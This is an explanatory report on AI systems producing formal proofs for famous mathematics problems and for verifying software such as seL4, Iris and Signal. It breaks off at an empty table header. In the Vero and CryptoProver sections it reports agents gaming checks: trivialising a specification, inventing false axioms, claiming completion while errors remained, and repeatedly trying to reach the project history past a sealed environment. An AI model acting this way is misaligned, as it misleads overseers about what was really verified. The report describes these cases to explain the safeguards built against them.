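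For a famous problem, the best protection against proving the wrong statement is a formal statement that other people wrote before the proof existed. Mathlib already had one for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude's final theorem implies it. Anthropic checked the proof with the comparator tool and with nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. A second kernel is a sensible precaution, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear to pass the check.

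A library is harder to check than a single theorem. Anyone who uses a result from the formal Stacks Project relies on the Lean statement of that result, so people would have to check thousands of statements.

### New theorems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. According to the proof, it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force and with finite energy throughout, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

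OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found the proof. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents the versions of the problem that would settle it with a yes or a no. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean.

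The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems. OpenAI's executives said solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Business Today repeats a figure of $15 million from The Guardian. This matches an estimate by the programmer Simon Willison, who priced all 300 billion tokens at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

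Cook estimates that formalizing the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, and he calls the drop to 17 hours a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed machine time, and he gives no cost for the computing, so his comparison measures speed rather than cost. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, but that further scrutiny was still to come.

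On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the hypothesis says that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have real part one half. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

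HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he chose the direction of the research from 6 October, and that he and Claude made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods. He credited Claude with key ideas and admitted that the proof uses techniques he doesn't fully understand. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used, so there is no good basis for estimating the cost.

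Checking the proof took about a day. On 21 November, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities certifying both the proof and its formal statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement and describes the checks. The communities ran the proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

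Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and ran two independent checkers on the proof. It had taken about six weeks to find, but nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports, and that it proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll wrote that version, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before any proof existed, so they could not have worded it to suit one. To test the wording further, Sutherland examined whether the proof also yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

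The proof also covers the part of the generalized Riemann hypothesis about a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Alpöge plans to rewrite the argument so that people can read it, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has released a draft explanation of the methods for his colleagues.

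## Does skill at mathematical proof carry over to software?

A proof assistant checks a theorem about a program in the same way as a theorem about prime numbers, so an AI system that can prove one might also be able to prove the other. Axiom Math, the start-up that later formalized the Stacks Project, claimed in March 2026 that skill at mathematics transfers to software, though it has a commercial interest in the answer. The evidence supports the claim for single statements. When people have already divided a software proof into lemmas, agents that run the best general models can prove nearly all of them. The agents are less reliable when they have to work out the lemmas and invariants themselves, and that work took most of the effort on seL4's largest proof.

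### What a theorem about software looks like

Many theorems about software have the form {P} C {Q}, called a Hoare triple, which means that if P holds before the program C runs, Q holds afterwards. The usual way to prove a triple is to work backwards from Q. For example, if C adds 1 to x and Q requires x to be at most 10, then Q holds afterwards exactly when x is at most 9 beforehand. This condition is called the weakest precondition, and the triple is true if P implies it. A longer program requires repeating the calculation from the last step to the first.

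He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give a typical example from seL4. The kernel records each permission to use some part of the system as a "capability", and stores it in a slot in memory. A theorem called cap_swap_valid_objs concerns the operation that exchanges the contents of two slots:

- P: the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (pointers to something that no longer exists), and both capabilities are valid for the slots involved.
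- C: the kernel swaps the two capabilities.
- Q: the kernel's memory still contains no dangling pointers.

A mathematician would find little of interest here, since a swap only moves capabilities that already exist. The human proof has three steps. The first replaces the operation's name with its definition. The second alternates simplification with wp, a command that does the backward reasoning, and relies on an earlier lemma about writing a capability into a slot. The third marks the proof as finished.

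Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the seL4 theorem. They recognised its source, but they misused the proof method wp and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages from Isabelle didn't help. The theorem is easy for someone who knows seL4's own commands and lemmas, but the models made errors with both.

Mathematicians who work in Lean share the definitions in Mathlib, whereas each software project defines its own programming language, data structures and rules. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its theorems from 23 Lean projects on software and programming languages. In the two largest projects, the definitions and lemma statements averaged 2.9 million tokens, far more than current models can use at once.

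Software proofs also contain long runs of dull cases. A system built by He and colleagues proved that if seL4's handler for memory faults exits with an error, any condition that held before it ran still holds. The proof took 29 steps, in three nearly identical branches for three parts of the handler. seL4's engineers had proved the same theorem in one line because they already had a lemma for each part.

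Concurrency, in which several threads share memory, is harder. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0, and each does it in three steps: read the counter, add 1, write the result. The steps can interleave in 20 ways. In 18 of them both threads read 0 before either writes, so the counter ends at 1 instead of 2.

A lock that admits one thread at a time solves the problem, but proving this takes an idea that isn't in the code. Let a be the amount the first thread has added so far, and b the amount the second has. The invariant is that the counter equals a + b whenever neither thread holds the lock. Each thread changes only its own number, from 0 to 1, so the counter ends at 2. The program never stores a or b, which exist only for the proof. Iris, a framework in Rocq for proofs about concurrent programs, has an elaborate theory of such "ghost" bookkeeping. Proving a single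 Iris lemma can take an expert hours or even days.

### Proving one lemma at a time

Early benchmarks of AI on verified software mostly consisted of small, separate programs. The best-known is *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where vericoding means writing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the benchmark covers Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each task concerns an individual function or algorithm, so a good score is weak evidence that AI could verify a system such as seL4.

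Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured how far such tasks are from real systems in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. Its 849 proof tasks come from eight systems that people had verified in Verus, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. The tasks averaged 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier Verus benchmarks. Loop invariants made up 64% of the human proofs in one of those earlier benchmarks, but less than 2% in the real systems, where experts relied much more on helper lemmas, using 2.6 per task.

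The first attempts on seL4 itself went badly. GPT-4 proved 27% of a sample of 340 theorems. In 2026 two teams did better with small models fine-tuned on seL4's existing proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%), with up to 256 attempts at each. The team gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used.

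He and colleagues built a search around a model of the same size. The model proposes many next steps, and Isabelle runs them. Other tools discard duplicates and any position that has a counterexample. If the search runs out of attempts, Isabelle's older automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries the most promising positions that remain. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test sets, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone.

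The 52% and 77.6% aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tried every theorem in one important file from each of ten categories, while He and colleagues mostly used a random selection. The higher figure also overstates the labour saved, because short proofs are easier. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36% of the lines in the human proofs, and it succeeded about 20% of the time when the human proof was longer than ten lines.

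Skill at mathematics contributed little to either result. Without the extra training on seL4, the two small models in He et al. proved 0.0% and 0.1% of the theorems, even with the search. The trained model's most common error by far was citing a lemma that didn't exist.

Xin and colleagues tested the transfer from mathematics more directly, on 500 theorems from their 23 projects. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that specialises in Lean proofs, proved about 5%. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, proved 41% when it received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, and 35% when it received as much of the whole project as would fit in the prompt. Some of this gap may be because Goedel-Prover-V2 has only 32 billion parameters. But Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, did only slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro on an easier set of 100 theorems,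 where it proved 69 and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65.

Results also depend heavily on the benchmark and the set-up. Claude Opus 4.5 proved only 31% of Xin and colleagues' theorems, even with the definitions and lemmas supplied, when it had eight attempts per theorem and could revise each up to three times. It proved 94% of Yang and colleagues' tasks, at an average of 15 minutes and $14 each, when it ran as an agent that could use Verus and keep revising until it chose to stop. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts on one operating-system project had not yet finished.

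*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. Its system, Aria (unrelated to the funding agency ARIA), runs Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and adds no special method for finding proofs. For each lemma, Kan and colleagues deleted the human proof and left the statement. The agent then wrote a complete proof, and if Rocq rejected it, the agent could use the error to try again, up to 30 times.

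The Aria prover proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris. It proved 79.2% of them at the first attempt, and none needed more than 28 retries. The work took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma, though one lemma took 4.7 hours. Nobody intervened between the start and the end. The Aria prover then proved three further groups of lemmas in full:

- 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a project built on Iris, which show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe, including its locks,
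- 318 lemmas about regular languages, of which an earlier AI prover had managed barely one in eight,
- 72 lemmas from the unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, which had no earlier Lean proofs.

### Finishing whole projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean with 2,705 specifications. Thirteen of the repositories are translated from Dafny, Verus and Rocq projects, and 30 from Python libraries. An agent receives the data types, the names and types of the functions, and the specifications. It has 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they meet every specification. In a second version, the agent receives working code and only has to write the proofs.

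Ye and colleagues count a repository as finished only if the agent proves every specification, because a bug could still violate any specification left unproved.

| Agent | Specifications proved (agent writes the code) | Repositories finished (agent writes the code) | Repositories finished (code supplied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort setting | 87.3% | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.5% | 8 | 10 |
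| GPT-5.5, medium effort setting | 65.0% | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.0% | 2 | 2 |

Every agent failed on the same ten repositories in both versions. The weaker agents finished none of the repositories that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had missed in both versions, so pooling the agents' results wouldn't have helped.

A repository has 63 specifications on average. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would prove all 63 about once in 5,000 tries. GPT-5.5 proved every specification in 27 of 43 repositories, so its failures must be clustered. In a few repositories, it got stuck on a group of related specifications.

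One of these clusters is in the piggybank repository, which describes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money. People can put money into it, and only the owner can smash it and take the money out. Every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications and failed on the same six, with or without the code. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, for instance that an attempt to insert a negative amount fails, and the agents can check the few things that might happen during the call. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or every history that leads there.

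According to one of the six, the balance the contract records equals the money in its account whenever no payment is waiting to go out. The natural proof is by induction, which means showing that the two amounts are equal at the start and that no event can make them differ. But when the owner smashes the piggybank, the contract sets the recorded balance to 0 and issues a payment, so the amounts differ until the payment goes through and the money leaves the account. The specification leaves out that interval, but the induction has to cover it.

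In outline, the solution is to prove a more general statement, A = R + W. Inserting money adds the same amount to A and R. Smashing moves R into W. When the payment goes through, A and W fall by the same amount. The equation therefore holds after all three events, and it reduces to A = R when nothing is waiting. Someone has to think of this equation, because it appears in neither the specification nor the code. No agent found an invariant that worked.

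Agents that write their own code can sometimes avoid needing an invariant. The Python library sortedcontainers uses binary search, which finds an item's place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Proving this code correct requires an invariant that everything before the range is smaller than the item and nothing after the range is. GPT-5.5 proved 24 of 49 specifications when it was given this code. When it could choose its own, it wrote code that reads through the list from the beginning, which needs no such invariant, and proved all 49.

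Another repository, munkres, assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Three of the four agents replaced its efficient algorithm with a search through every possible assignment. With 20 workers there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so the program would be too slow to use. It still meets every specification, because none of them covers speed. At least two of GPT-5.5's 27 finished repositories therefore contain code that couldn't replace the original.

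Agents also found ways to satisfy Lean without verifying the program. During the benchmark's development, an agent working on shortest paths defined its function as whatever answer the specification called for, which made the proof trivial. It then used a feature of Lean to make the computer run a real algorithm instead. The results matched the reference program's on 20,440 test graphs, but the proof didn't cover the code that ran. Ye and colleagues now reject any implementation that uses this feature. Kan and colleagues needed a safeguard similar to Lean's comparator tool to check that the agent hadn't dropped or weakened the original lemma.

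### Why one system proves everything and another gets stuck

The Aria prover proved every lemma it tried, while the best agent on Vero left 16 of 43 repositories unfinished. The most likely explanation is that people had already planned the Aria prover's proofs. Iris's developers spent more than a decade arranging their library into thousands of lemmas, many of which follow easily from earlier ones. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs but kept the definitions and lemma statements. In their logs, the agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof.

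The translation of Iris into Lean gives some idea of how much the size of the steps matters. Three files contain 49 lemmas in Rocq, and the Aria prover got 75.5% of them right at the first attempt. The Lean versions divide the same material into 72 smaller lemmas, and Aria got 90.3% of those right at the first attempt.

Vero's agents had to create those intermediate steps. In the repositories that agents finished, about 70% of the proof lines were in helper lemmas the agents had written. Ye and colleagues then took one successful set of proofs and looked at how the other runs did on the same specifications. When agents wrote the code, the success rate was 84% for specifications that needed no helper lemma and 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

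Yang and colleagues tested how much supplied lemmas help. They ran the 460 tasks for which human experts had used helper lemmas, both with and without the lemma statements. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. So a strong model can usually supply its own lemmas for a single function. The exception was the hardest system, the Anvil controller for Kubernetes (software for managing large groups of servers), where Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without the lemmas, at an average cost of $96 each. Even these tasks were easier than Vero's, because they came with a specification for every function that the target function used.

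Supplying the statements of relevant definitions and lemmas made far more difference to the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on seL4. It proved 24 of 105 theorems without them and 57 with them.

Agents can still find invariants in some cases. One specification in a Vero repository for a deposit contract requires that handling a batch of deposits together give the same result as handling them one at a time. A direct induction fails because each step depends on the state so far being valid and on several of its properties being unchanged. GPT-5.5 identified this problem and proved five facts together in a single induction. It completed the repository with 99 helper lemmas and about 6,000 lines of proof.

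Claude Opus 4.8, which finished eight repositories, is a later version of the model that the Aria prover used, so weaker models don't explain the conflict. Changing the effort setting took GPT-5.5 from two finished repositories to 27.

Lack of time explains some of it. Ninety minutes for 63 specifications leaves 86 seconds to write the code and proof for each, whereas the Aria prover averaged 321 seconds per lemma. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when time ran out, and had not started on about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. The limit seems to have mattered less for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, which finished 25 of the 27 repositories it completed in the first 45 minutes.

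A much larger budget could still change the result. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-5.5 left seven specifications of the deposit contract unproved, including its main invariant, because it lacked one lemma. In the later round, the same model at the same setting found that lemma. Ye and colleagues conclude that budget and organisation, not ability, had limited the model in the earlier round. Nobody has reported putting nearly as much effort into the ten unsolved repositories as OpenAI put into the Navier–Stokes problem.

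Memorisation is harder to rule out. Iris has been public since 2015, so Opus 4.7 may well have seen its proofs in training. Kan and colleagues ran the agent without access to the internet or the project's history, and its proofs differed from the originals except on trivial one-line lemmas. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of their model's successful proofs differed from the human ones. But a model could write a different proof and still remember which approach had worked. Even the 72 Lean lemmas don't rule out memorisation, because the same material exists in Rocq with proofs.

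Better evidence comes from Atmosphere, an operating system that is one of the eight systems in Yang and colleagues' tests. Its code wasn't public when they began testing, so the models couldn't have trained on it. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks, almost the same as its overall rate. A model can therefore score highly without having memorised the code when people supply the lemma statements.

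Public proofs also gave Vero's agents little visible help. All the Lean code in Vero is new, but 13 of its projects are translated from Dafny, Verus or Rocq projects that contain formal proofs. Every agent failed on the same five of these 13, and on five of the 30 Python libraries. The 13 translated projects are also much larger than the Python libraries, which probably explains the higher failure rate.

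The two sets of results also differ in subject. Iris is largely about concurrency, but Vero has no concurrent protocols, because they were hard to translate into Lean projects of a moderate size. The Aria prover has shown that AI can prove lemmas about concurrent programs once people have stated them, but Vero doesn't test whether AI can find the invariants for such programs. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark from November, comes closer to testing this because it covers repairing proofs about concurrent Verus programs, although repair starts from an existing proof. *SeVerus* (2026), from the same month, is another benchmark for verifying Rust.

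Vero's agents also ran on earlier models than the ones that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes proof. Newer agents will probably finish more of the 43 repositories. If they finish the ten that no agent has finished, it will matter whether they write efficient code, as an industrial project would need, or choose programs that are easy to prove correct.

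## What have the largest AI-run verification projects delivered, and at what price?

Between August and November 2026, three teams used AI agents to verify software that many people already run. Researchers, mostly at Stanford University, verified a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries can't crash. Google DeepMind verified some of Signal's own encryption code. All three teams verified existing code, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against, and each had a different way of deciding what to prove.

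### The arithmetic behind Signal's encryption

The Stanford project is the cheapest of the three. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project's system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the work took half a day and less than $500, when similar work had taken three specialists five months. These figures are close, but the magazine wrongly reports that the tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol. Signal uses the library as one component, while the protocol, meaning the rules for which keys two phones exchange and when, is separate code.

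The library calculates with whole numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. These numbers have up to 77 digits, too many for a processor to handle in one piece, so the code splits each number into parts and carries between them. A missed carry might affect only a tiny fraction of inputs, which makes it hard to catch by testing. A typical requirement, slightly simplified, is:

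value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod p

Here, "value" turns the stored parts back into the number they represent.

The team supplied specifications for the library's public functions, which other programs call, and a fixed set of definitions and basic arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms that Verus accepts without proof. The agent, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, had to write all the intermediate specifications and prove that the code met the public ones. A control program went through the modules in an order that people had chosen. For each module, it started a new session, ran Verus on the result and sent the agent any failures.

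The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors, and the code was unchanged. An earlier human proof has 235 proof functions; the agent's has 196 and about half as many lines. Of the 196, 108 have no counterpart in the human version, so the agent planned much of the proof itself. Vero's agents often failed at this kind of planning, but they had only 90 minutes and nobody had chosen the order of work for them.

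In an earlier attempt, the team removed 1,178 proofs from the human version and asked the agent to replace them. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had made up, ten of them false. One axiom was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Two different strings would then both be the compressed form of the same point, and therefore equal. Given that contradiction, Verus will accept a proof of any statement. Another five proofs worked in their own modules but broke other modules.

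The agent's instructions had forbidden new axioms and broken modules, but no software enforced these rules. An automatic check did enforce another rule, that the agent must not change the specification it was proving, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds of work. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so the problem wasn't a lack of ability. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing notes. They added automatic checks, eight in all, that reject cheats of this kind, but they acknowledge that the checks can't catch kinds of cheating that no one has anticipated.

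These safeguards also saved money. In a comparison run, the same model worked without the control program, the search tools or the checks. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. According to its logs, it tried 38 times to look through the project's history, where it might have found a finished proof, but the sealed environment blocked every attempt.

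Sun and colleagues point out that the 11.4 hours and the five months measure different things. The five months are calendar time, so if all three specialists worked full time, they put in 15 person-months, which would cost about $174,000 at the rate implied by seL4's budget. The 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied the public requirements, the trusted facts, the division into modules, the order of work and the control program. The team had also tuned its system on this same library. AI probably saved a great deal of labour here, but nobody has measured how much.

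CryptoProver then verified a previously unverified version of the ChaCha20 cipher from the RustCrypto project. People wrote a formal version of the cipher's public standard and checked it independently. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover the portable code but not the faster versions that process several values at once.

Both proofs show that the code computes the right result, but not that the encryption is secure or that the requirements were the right ones. An attacker might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

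### Crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic and Theorem started from tests instead of standards. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to find ones that crash it. To fuzz a library, developers write a small test program, or entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects these test programs for open-source software, and all 123 libraries came from there, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

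Every fuzz test implies a requirement, because the program shouldn't crash whatever the bytes are. Claude turned the existing tests into formal specifications, which in outline read:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a check the developer has written into the program. For example, if a test asserts that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the proof covers that.

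A fuzzer can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Testing every eight-byte input would take 585 years, as with the pairs of numbers in the earlier example, and a 64 MB input is about eight million times as long as an eight-byte one.

Claude proved the specification for 239 entry points, about two per library. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports a total of roughly 180 million lines of proof, with a typical proof running to about 600,000. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq checked the proofs, so people didn't have to read them.

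Attempts at such proofs also expose bugs. For example, a program might write to position n − 1 of a block of memory, where n is an unsigned counter of the items left to process. The proof has to show that n − 1 is a valid position. If n can be 0, n − 1 wraps round to an enormous number, the write goes outside the block, and the proof can't be completed. One of the bugs Claude found was of this type, in decompression code where a counter could cause an out-of-bounds write.

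Another was in an image decoder. Triggering it took an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so it's no surprise that fuzzers had missed it. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic error that let a program get round a restriction on loading files. RBC-Ukraine, which takes its account from another news site, puts the total at hundreds of bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that some had gone unnoticed for years. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs, so in those cases the guarantee doesn't cover anyone still running the old version.

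The proofs cover only programs that run a single thread and include all their libraries in one file, in a simplified model of Linux. They apply to RISC-V machine code, so they don't cover what a different compiler produces from the same source code for most phones and computers, which use other processors. The 64 MB limit also matters, because a bug like the one in the image decoder could need a slightly larger file. The proofs also don't cover functions that none of the chosen tests reach. A library could return wrong answers without crashing, so whether fuzz tests make good specifications is a separate question.

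### Signal's own encryption code

Google DeepMind took on a much harder requirement, that Signal's code keeps messages secret from an attacker. On 10 November 2026, it presented AlphaProof Code, a system of Gemini agents, and a proof about libsignal, the library that contains Signal's protocol.

The requirement is hard to state because Signal is meant to limit the damage even when an attacker steals a key. In a simplified version of the protocol, two phones share a secret key k₁. For message number i, each phone calculates two new keys:

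- mᵢ = F(kᵢ), which encrypts the message
- kᵢ₊₁ = G(kᵢ), which replaces kᵢ

F and G are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies k₅ from a phone can work out k₆ and every later key, but not k₄, so the earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages too, the phones regularly exchange fresh secrets and mix them into the keys. The thief then can't work out the new keys without still having access to the phone.

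Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof covers two parts of the real protocol. PQXDH establishes the first shared secret, even if the recipient is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys, and includes a component designed to resist quantum computers. The team proved that both parts provide confidentiality, authentication (each side really is talking to the other) and protection after certain key thefts.

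The proof has two parts, because a sound design doesn't protect users if the code departs from it, for example by using one key for two messages. About 1.2 million lines of Lean prove that the protocol has the required security properties. Another 5.3 million prove, instruction by instruction, that the compiled program follows the protocol on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processors in most phones. As in Anthropic's project, this means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. seL4's team needed two person-years to do the same for its C code.

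According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team defined the scope and wrote separate instructions for agents that wrote specifications, wrote proofs or coordinated the others. The agents first used Lean to describe the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of a Linux process. They and the researchers then drafted the specifications for Signal's cryptography, and the agents wrote the proofs.

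People had more to do here than in the other two projects. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), experts reviewed every specification. After the proofs were finished, agents audited them and marked 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines. The team wrote in its paper, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

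The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the guarantee. Those lines are only 0.4% of the total, but they are far more to check than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line.

The whole project took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that DeepMind did the work for free and didn't disclose what it cost. It adds that the team worked faster because the Signal Foundation had already supported the verification of parts of the code. The verification company Cryspen carried out one of these earlier projects. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code. The proofs covered only the core of Signal's new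 post-quantum component, and Cryspen judged a proof of the full codebase to be "still some distance away".

DeepMind's team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. To test whether the method would notice a real one, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. UA.News reports that the code could then no longer be verified, but ETV Bharat reports that the system proved each faulty version was insecure. Such a proof would establish that the code is flawed, while a failure to verify it may only mean that the agents weren't good enough. The test was also small, with only two bugs, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

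The researchers claim to be the first to verify the implementation of a widely deployed protocol of this kind by any method. The claim depends on what counts as "of this kind", since verified versions of individual ciphers, and of parts of Signal, already existed. ETV Bharat's headline also applies the result to WhatsApp. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proof covers only one compiled copy of libsignal, so a different build would need its own proof.

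The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work as described. These probably include the kind of arithmetic that Sun and colleagues verified, so the two projects did different tasks, and in principle each covers some of what the other leaves out. Combining the two proofs would require someone to show that their requirements match, because one is a Verus proof about Rust source code and the other is a Lean proof about a compiled program.

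Even a complete proof of libsignal would not cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a tampered copy of Signal that also sends the user's messages to somebody else. The encryption would work perfectly, and the proof would still be valid.

### Commercial tools and Apple's library

Harmonic, the company behind the Aristotle prover, announced on 27 October 2026 that Aristotle could now verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. CNA relays a claim from the US fusion laboratory DIII-D that Aristotle took only four hours to recreate some of its reactor's control code from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. That is fast, but neither number shows what Aristotle proved about the software, which is what matters for a reactor. CNA also reports that researchers had recently used Harmonic's technology to find critical bugs in PHP, the programming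 language behind many websites, and that users rushed to install the fixes.

Chip manufacturers, including Nvidia, are testing the tool, according to Inc. Russia. Nvidia's investment arm has also invested in Harmonic, so Nvidia's interest isn't independent evidence that the tool works.

Apple has verified one of its cryptographic libraries, but Inc. Russia presents the case mainly as a reason for caution. Apple's specialists are conservative about updating the library because audits take so long. seL4's engineers had a similar problem with re-verification. AI could help a great deal with such updates if agents can repair old proofs as cheaply as they write new ones. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the proofs their agent wrote will be easy to maintain.

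Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told the magazine that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. He sells an alternative to proof, so he has a reason to stress this. But like those defects, the two bugs in the Lean version of zlib were outside what the proofs covered.

### Comparing the prices

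The most useful price for comparison comes from a smaller project. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that verified Rust code for several cryptographic standards, including SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The agents, at first mostly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. The cost averaged a few dollars per line of Rust but varied widely by algorithm and model.

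seL4 cost $362 per line, so the price seems to have fallen about a hundredfold. Some of that drop comes from the choice of code. A published standard says exactly what a cryptographic function must compute, and such functions have few of the invariants that took up so much of the work on seL4. The seL4 figure also pays for people's time, while the newer one appears to count mainly the use of the models.

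On the same assumptions as before, the $467 in model fees for curve25519-dalek is worth paying wherever a failure would cost more than about $31,000, whereas the threshold for seL4 was $190 million. But somebody also has to write the requirements for curve25519-dalek, and even a few days of a specialist's time cost more than $467.

The costs of the two largest projects can only be guessed. The Hacker News estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem works out at about 2 cents a line. At that rate, Anthropic's 180 million lines would cost about $4 million, or $17,000 per entry point, and DeepMind's 6.5 million lines about $150,000. These figures could easily be ten times too high or too low, because the formal mathematics projects ranged from a quarter of a cent to 77 cents a line. Proofs about machine code may also be more repetitive than mathematics, and so cheaper. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic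 expects better models and reused proofs to make verifying critical components much cheaper, which suggests that the present cost still matters.

| Project | What the proof covers | Size | Time and cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
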